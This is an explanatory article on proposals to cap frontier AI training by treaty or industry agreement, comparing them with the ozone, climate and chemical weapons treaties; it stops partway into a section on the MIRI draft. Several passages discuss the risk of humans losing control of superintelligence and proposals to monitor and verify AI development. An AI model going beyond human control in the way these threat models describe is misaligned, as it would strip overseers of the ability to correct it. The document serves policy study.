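# International limits on AI development and the comparison with climate and industrial treaties

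## What would be limited, and by whom

Proposals for international limits on AI development would have a group of states or companies cap or slow the building of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They range from treaties that would forbid training runs above a fixed size, possibly for decades, to looser understandings among a few firms not to build faster than their safeguards improve. No state has yet accepted a binding cap.

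Because AI has no precedent, people debating these proposals compare them to agreements that already restrain an industry. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the Kyoto and Paris agreements on climate, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. How well each comparison fits depends on what an AI agreement would restrict and whom it would bind, and the proposals differ much on both.

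### Training a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network. Developers produce these numbers through training rather than writing them by hand, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve later attempts. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

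Training compute is the total number of calculations used in this process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running continuously for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 19 followed by 19 zeros.

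GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful reference point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that its training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but marks the estimate as low-precision because it is based on the hardware and the duration of the run. At the A100 chip's full rated speed, that is about 110,000 chip-weeks, or about eleven weeks on 10,000 chips. Real training runs need more chips or more time because chips run below their rated speed. Training runs have also grown since GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, a later model from xAI, is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twenty-two times as much, and by around mid-2025 its list included 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP.

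There is no settled definition of which computation counts towards a model's training total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because post-training usually added only around 1 per cent to the total and developers repeat it many times on the same model. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes all computation used to improve the model before release. The choice hardly affected the total in 2024, but it matters more now, since Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting finished models compute for longer before they answer.

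### Why most proposals cap compute

Data, algorithms and compute are the three technical inputs to a model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is far easier to regulate than the other two. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply to a particular buyer. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, which gives outsiders something to detect. Computing operations are also easy to measure and report. Finally, a small number of firms dominates several key steps in making the chips, so a rule that binds those firms affects nearly everyone.

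Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws", and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or lose control of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a pause mechanism, accordingly calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. A fixed compute limit also allows stronger models over time, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve.

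Existing law already uses compute thresholds to trigger extra duties for developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train the model. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute as a first filter, but advise against letting compute alone decide which safety measures a model needs. A compute cap, a legal ceiling on the training compute of a single model, relies far more on the compute figure, because training above the ceiling is illegal.

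Such caps are nonetheless central to the treaty literature. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that the proposed international agreements largely rely on controlling hardware. Their table of thresholds shows four proposals with bans that start at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is at the strict end, with a ban that starts at about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. A cap at that level would go further than freezing the frontier, because it would outlaw new training at a scale that developers passed years ago, though people could keep using existing models.

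| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁰ | One A100 chip running for a week | about 1/110,000 |
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring begin in the plan of Scher and colleagues | about 1/2,100 |
| 10²⁴ | The ban begins in the same plan | about 1/21 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk | about half |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, as Epoch AI estimates it | 1 |
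| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok-3, as Epoch AI estimates it | about 22 times |
| 10²⁷ | The highest ban that Koopmanschap and Barten list | about 48 times |

According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers set common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and partly on other tests. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Such a limit tracks capability more closely than a compute cap, but it lacks the advantage that Heim and Koessler stress, because perplexity cannot be measured until a model at least partly exists.

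### Why anyone would want a limit, and why others do not

Much of the support for limits on AI development comes from fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody knows how to give such a system human values and that losing control of it would plausibly end in human extinction. They expect a halt to also reduce other dangers, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the risk that new military capabilities lead one state to strike before its rival does. They acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

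Opponents consider drawbacks of this kind sufficient reason to reject limits. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he considers "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A more cautious objection is that governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work. Bengio and colleagues treat this as one half of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

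The speed of progress makes the dilemma worse. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026, based on evidence from before December 2025, that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. By 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. The future pace of progress is uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues consider both a plateau before 2030 and a dramatic acceleration plausible.

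### Four arrangements that share a name

Writers use "consortium" and "coalition" for at least four different things, and an argument for one may not support another.

The most centralised arrangement is a treaty body with the sole right to build advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member states would continue development in one laboratory that they run together, and forbid it everywhere else in their territory.

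States can also cap training without developing AI jointly. In the plan of Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition whose members each keep their own developers below a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and check that the other members do the same. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The plan has no joint laboratory, but it includes a globally monitored development project among the conditions under which the parties might one day lift the restrictions.

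Companies can agree to limits among themselves without a treaty. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal calls on the other leading developers to join it in committing never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. Companies could reach such an agreement much faster than governments could ratify a treaty. But it would bind only the companies that sign, and a company that broke it would not face the sanctions that states can impose on one another.

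Another option is a joint research project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its members pool money, equipment and scientists, while their own companies carry on as before. Sastry and colleagues list a "joint AI megaproject" among the uses of compute policy, and list changing the overall pace of AI progress separately. They are right to separate the two, because a joint project may spread the benefits of AI more widely, but it adds another frontier developer unless its members also agree to hold back elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol is no guide to such a project, because the project alone restrains nobody. For the purpose of limits, a consortium is a group of states or companies that jointly limits AI development, whether or not it also runs the only permitted project.

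### Why restraint needs an agreement at all

The many people in the AI industry who are worried could in principle slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind the others. The same problem arises at an open-air concert where the audience is sitting on the grass. When a man near the front stands up to get a better view, the people behind him have to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is standing, less comfortable and seeing no better than before. Nobody wanted this, but nobody can fix it alone, because the first person to sit down again can't see the stage.

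Economists call this a collective action problem. Each actor prefers that all hold back, but each gains by going ahead alone. A spectator who stands while the others sit is a free rider, because he gets a better view only because they stay seated.

Scher and colleagues describe worried AI developers as caught in the same way. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. A developer who believes advanced AI is dangerous can therefore conclude that stopping would change only who builds it first. In November 2026, for example, A News reported that OpenAI had cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

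Breaking an AI agreement is harder to see than standing up at a concert, because training runs take place inside closed buildings. The agreement therefore needs verification, a way for the parties to check that the others keep it. The concert example also assumes that everyone would rather sit. A government that thinks the danger is small and the benefits are huge does not want joint restraint, and no assurance about its rivals will change that. Someone would have to persuade it or give it another reason to join. Payoff tables, which show what each side gains or loses under every combination of choices, help distinguish this kind of refusal from free-riding.

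There are four positions on what the existing treaties imply for AI. The first is that states should cap training by treaty, much as they control the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The second is that states should rely on pledges, permits and clubs like those in climate policy. The third is that developers should coordinate a slowdown themselves. The fourth is that AI differs too much from ozone and climate for a cap to make sense. The disagreement is about whether anyone can count the thing to be limited, whether others would see a member cheating, whether the cheater would benefit, and whether enough countries would join.

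## How the ozone, climate and chemical weapons treaties limit industry

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of certain chemicals a country makes and buys. The climate agreements cover gases emitted by nearly every part of an economy. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids one use of chemicals that factories may otherwise make and sell. These treaties bind states, so each state that joins, called a party, must regulate the companies on its territory.

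### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and aerosol sprays in the 1930s. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), CFCs circulate for decades without reacting, until ultraviolet light in the upper stratosphere breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine repeatedly destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists at the Halley research station in Antarctica reported that the ozone above them was thinning sharply every spring.

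In March of that year, shortly before the news broke, governments had adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a framework convention, which sets general aims and institutions and leaves binding limits to later protocols. Its parties promised to share research and take "appropriate measures", but they did not have to cut any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added the cuts thirty months later, in September 1987. Sands and Galizzi (2012) attribute this step to new evidence that emissions were depleting the ozone layer. Scientists had not yet shown that harm was occurring, so governments had to justify the cuts as a precaution.

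### Counting supply instead of use

Nobody could have measured the CFCs leaking from hundreds of millions of refrigerators and spray cans, so the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol limited supply. Article 1 defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, where production excludes any amount destroyed by approved methods. A government can calculate this using data from a few chemical plants and its customs records, without knowing who used the gas or when it escaped.

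A hypothetical country that made 90,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986, imported 10,000 and exported 20,000 would have consumed 90,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 = 80,000 tonnes. The exported gas would still count, as consumption in the countries that bought it.

The chemicals differ in how much ozone they destroy, so the Protocol multiplies each tonnage by an ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 set at 1. CFC-12 is also rated 1, but CFC-113 is rated 0.8, so 10,000 tonnes of it count as 8,000. The limit applies to the weighted total for a group of chemicals, so a country can keep making a CFC that has no good replacement if it makes larger cuts to another in the same group.

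The limits that governments signed in 1987, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989. Consumption then had to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The imaginary country could thus consume 80,000 tonnes a year at first, then 64,000, then 40,000. Similar limits applied to production, but producers could exceed them by 10 or 15 per cent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, were subject only to a freeze.

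Some of these rules suited particular countries. States already building CFC plants under national legislation could add those plants' output to their 1986 baseline, within a per-capita limit, which fit the Soviet Union's five-year plan. Small producers could transfer production quotas to one another, so a country could close an inefficient plant and let another country make its share. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly.

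### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

A 50 per cent cut would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last so long that their chlorine would have kept accumulating. But Article 2 of the Protocol lets the parties tighten the limits through a procedure called adjustment. Panels of experts review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Any proposed adjustment must reach the parties six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

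An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice. This is unusual in international law, where a state can generally refuse a new obligation by not ratifying it. The procedure applies only to chemicals the treaty already lists. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

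According to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, the parties used both procedures at their second and fourth meetings. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The imaginary country's limit therefore fell to zero two and a half years before the original schedule would have cut it to 40,000 tonnes. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000) lists five rounds of changes between 1990 and 1999.

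### Non-parties and poorer countries

If only some countries had cut CFCs, factories could have moved to the others, a problem known as leakage. Article 4 of the Protocol addresses this by restricting trade with non-parties, the states that have not joined. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They later also had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-parties and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party that could show it met the limits could ask the parties for an exemption.

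The accounting rules added to the pressure. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. If 5,000 of the imaginary country's 20,000 exported tonnes had gone to non-parties, its consumption would have been 85,000 tonnes instead of 80,000.

Developing countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and wanted affordable refrigerators. Article 5 of the Protocol gave a ten-year delay to those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. These countries froze their CFC consumption in 1999 and had to end it by 2010. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

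The fund's budget is shrinking. It was a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

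### Substitutes and DuPont

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It began researching substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further American regulation looked unlikely. The substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a legal limit on CFCs. In September 1986, a year before the Protocol, the company announced its support for international limits. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

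When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had no ready substitute. Firms developed many substitutes after the Protocol had guaranteed a market for them, and this progress made it easier for the parties to agree on faster cuts. Some uses needed no new chemical. Electronics makers, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water, or changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

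In refrigeration and air conditioning, manufacturers first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which destroy less ozone, and then switched to HFCs, which destroy none. But HFCs are very powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The parties responded with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which brings HFCs under the same system of production and consumption limits to reduce warming rather than to protect the ozone layer. The Commission cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

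### How the parties check the Protocol, and what it achieved

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Each party reports its own production, imports and exports every year, and since the late 1990s parties have also had to license trade in the chemicals it controls. When a party fails to comply, a committee of the parties discusses the case and usually agrees on a plan for returning to the limits. Scientists separately measure the gases in the atmosphere, and in 2018 their measurements revealed that someone was secretly producing CFC-11.

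Atmospheric measurements also disagree with official figures for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making another refrigerant. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties, at their November 2026 meeting, encouraged countries to share their measurements and asked for more analysis. The parties failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, mostly in the Global South.

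The Protocol has nonetheless succeeded in its main task. Parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and every country has ratified the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

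The size of the ozone hole still varies a lot with the weather. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger than its actual 10.5 million if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

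One weakness of the Montreal Protocol's accounting rule is that it does not count feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Feedstock was not expected to reach the air, but some of it leaks. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, along with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

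### Kyoto: national targets with legal force

Climate negotiators began in the same way, with a framework convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and gave each industrialised country a legally binding emissions target. Together the targets required a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Emissions were measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts several gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

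Each Kyoto target worked as a five-year emissions budget. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a 6 per cent cut could emit an average of 94 million tonnes a year, or 470 million tonnes over the period. If it emitted more, it could buy unused allowances from another country with a target, or credits from projects that cut emissions in a developing country. A country that still exceeded its budget had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. It could avoid this penalty by declining a target for the next period. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto placed no trade restrictions on countries that stayed out.

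The Kyoto Protocol set no targets for developing countries, including China. According to Perlo (2025) in *After Paris*, American politicians saw that binding cuts would put the United States at a disadvantage while China could burn coal freely. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement before the negotiations ended. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, which Perlo says "essentially scuttled" the attempt to cap carbon.

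Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw, and it left a year later, before anyone could hold it to its target. Its environment minister said that complying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of allowances and credits.

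Perlo also writes that many countries missed their targets. Several did emit more than their budgets, but those that stayed in the Protocol formally met their obligations by buying allowances and credits. Former communist countries had many to sell because their industries had collapsed after 1990. High compliance therefore had little effect on the atmosphere, and global emissions kept rising. An amendment with new targets for 2013 to 2020 was ratified so slowly that it entered into force only on the last day of that period.

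### Paris: pledges that each country sets for itself

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly all countries make climate commitments, but each chooses its own. Every five years, a party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which should go further than its last one. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the pledge and report on its progress. A government that submits a weak pledge, or tries to meet a strong one and fails, has not broken the agreement. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

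If the agreement enforces anything, it is openness. Experts review each country's reports, and other governments can question them. Every five years, a global stocktake compares collective progress with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision at the climate conference in Antalya, counted 167 parties with new pledges and 140 first progress reports by mid-November 2026.

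The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined within months under President Biden. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the country has been outside the agreement since January 2026. Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report Despite Progress World Still Far Behind Climate Targets* reports that the second withdrawal was expected to add about 0.1°C to projected warming. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

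Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what the temperature goals require. In its October 2026 report, UNEP concludes that warming will exceed 1.5°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Even on the most favourable path UNEP considers, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling. That path requires emissions to drop 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035, whereas current pledges, if fully met, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, gives the 2035 gap as 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2025. Measured against a path that stays below 2°C, the gap is 6 billion tonnes.

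Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and full delivery of the pledges would lead to 2.6°C. Mail & Guardian attributes the apparent narrowing of the gap between pledges and policies largely to the American withdrawal. UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with the country's current policies, which removed a large unfulfilled pledge from the total.

The draft decision from Antalya presents the record more favorably, noting that some projections from before the agreement had warming above 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their plans. It is hard to say how much of that improvement is due to the agreement. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it also finds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

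### The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspecting civilian plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. It cannot ban every chemical used in them, because many have ordinary uses. Factories make plastics with phosgene, for example, which killed soldiers in the First World War. The Convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the type and amount fit that purpose.

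To check this, the Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry needs them. A company that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year must report it to its government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW can inspect larger plants.

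| Group | Example | Rules for industry |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapon agents with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | For most, declaration above 1 tonne a year and inspection above 10 tonnes |
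| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year and inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many common industrial products | In general, declaration and inspection above 200 tonnes a year |

The last group matters because a plant that makes harmless organic chemicals may have equipment that could make weapons. On a routine visit, inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice, and plants in the last two groups get 120 hours. Companies can protect trade secrets through "managed access", which lets them cover equipment or restrict entry to a room if they give inspectors another way to check compliance. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, states had declared around 5,000 plants and the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year.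 That is an average of about one visit per plant every twenty years, though inspectors visited the more dangerous plants more often.

Routine inspections cover only what a country has declared. For hidden sites, the Convention provides challenge inspections, which any party can demand anywhere on another party's territory at as little as twelve hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. No party is known to have requested one, despite several public accusations of cheating. A government that did so would risk a retaliatory inspection at home, and embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing.

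The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with non-parties. Parties may not supply them with Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and must obtain a guarantee of peaceful use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals. These rules now affect very few countries, since 193 states have joined, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

The Convention's largest achievement is the destruction, by 2023, of every stockpile its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly Russian and American. Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem. Syria joined in 2013 under Bashar al-Assad and handed over a declared stockpile. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in May 2026, after Assad's fall, the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons there with the new government's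 help. Inspectors also gained access to sites they previously could not enter.

Russia is the other main case. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which a British delegate gave in November 2026, calls Russia "the gravest threat to the Convention". Britain accuses Russia of poisonings with nerve agents and of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Visits to declared civilian plants could hardly have prevented these alleged acts by a state and its armed forces.

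### The four agreements compared

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | National greenhouse gas emissions | Emissions, at levels each country chooses | Chemical weapons, with controls on chemicals that could become weapons |
| Who is bound | All countries, with later deadlines for developing ones | Industrialised countries that ratified | Nearly all countries, but not to the result; the United States is out | 193 states |
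| How parties check it | National reports, trade licences and atmospheric measurements | National reports with expert review | National reports with expert review and a five-yearly stocktake | Declarations and routine inspections; challenge inspections on paper |
| What happens to outsiders | No trade in the chemicals or in some products containing them | No trade penalty | No trade penalty | No supply of the more dangerous chemicals |
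| What it achieved | 99.5 per cent phase-out; the ozone layer is recovering | Compliance on paper by those that stayed; global emissions rose | Lower projected warming, but pledges still lead to about 2.6°C | Destruction of all stockpiles declared by 2023; some hidden weapons and continued use |

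## The case for a treaty cap on training, modelled on production controls

Supporters of a treaty cap on training hope to control frontier AI through the few factories that make its chips, as the Montreal Protocol controlled CFCs through the few factories that produced them. Carbon dioxide cannot be controlled this way because it comes from cars, boilers and power stations everywhere.

### Why training looks like CFC manufacture

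Chip-making is even more concentrated than CFC-making was. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, a far larger share than DuPont had of CFCs. Probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips, and they need machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think governments could monitor production.

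In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. They expected the number to grow as chips became cheaper.

Supporters of a cap also argue that an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten everyone whichever country built it, just as CFCs harm people whichever country releases them. If so, winning the race to build it is worth nothing, and each government has a selfish reason to want everyone stopped, itself included. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough reason to stop, because nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. A government that puts the chance near zero has no such reason, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government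 was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

Supporters of a training cap would impose it before there is proof of danger, just as governments cut CFCs before there was proof of harm. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If governments wait until someone has trained a dangerous model, they will have to control how people use it as well as how developers train the next one, and chips will have spread to more places in the meantime.

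The comparison with CFCs is weakest when it comes to how the product is used. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could cut production of CFCs almost to zero because substitutes replaced them. But the chips that train a frontier model also run existing chatbots, which most supporters of a cap would allow. Their proposals therefore combine controls on who makes and buys chips with a ban on using them for large training runs, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on a particular use of chemicals.

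### MAGIC: one laboratory with a monopoly

Only MAGIC, the treaty body with a single shared laboratory, would be allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban on everyone else would have covered models as large as those already on sale in 2023.

One proposed version of the cap has two thresholds. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", a developer would have to report its training run to its own government and accept audits. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", the run would be illegal by default. Member states would enforce the ban through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and already track how much each customer uses. Later, the members would keep a directory of chips and refuse to export chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. These export restrictions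 resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-parties.

The laboratory would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable systems that its scientists could prove safe. It would move on to stronger ones only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such discoveries cost almost nothing to share, so every member could have them. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the laboratory somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, disconnect its most sensitive systems from outside networks and monitor the private lives of its staff.

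Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, because countries agreed to give up CFCs and industry moved to safer HFCs. Under MAGIC, the substitute would be AI that is safe by design. DuPont had begun work on CFC substitutes before the Protocol, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs. They add that safer systems may be slower to develop and less useful, and that research on them could backfire. For instance, a method for getting more ability out of a small model might make the largest models much more powerful if it leaked.

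The Protocol is also no precedent for the monopoly, because it reduced everyone's production and never gave one producer the right to continue alone. Hausenloy and colleagues take CERN and ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, as models for the shared laboratory. They don't address political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could adopt national bans first and turn them into a treaty later.

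### A treaty text for the cap

Miotti (2023) drafted the legal text for such a ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its "Moratorium Threshold" is again 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of models above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a 20,000th of GPT-4's training compute, would have to show that they follow rules on security, risk assessment and outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve.

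The draft is stricter than you would expect from its numerical limits, because it requires states to ban possessing and using models above the moratorium threshold, as well as developing them. This would have made GPT-4 illegal. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, limited new CFCs but let people keep their old refrigerators. The draft also bans human-level AI, however little compute it takes to build, although nobody could apply that rule before testing the finished system.

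Miotti leaves much of the enforcement to later talks. The parties would report where they keep large numbers of advanced chips and practise stopping a training run in an emergency. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith over independent inspections and an international agency, which could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Ozone negotiators, by contrast, set up institutions before they agreed any cuts. Under Miotti's text, governments would accept a far more costly limit before they knew how anyone would check compliance.

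### The MIRI draft and its two-member council

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an agreement in November 2025 that covers enforcement in much more detail. They give each of its fifteen articles a commentary and a list of precedents, though they call many of the numbers guesses.

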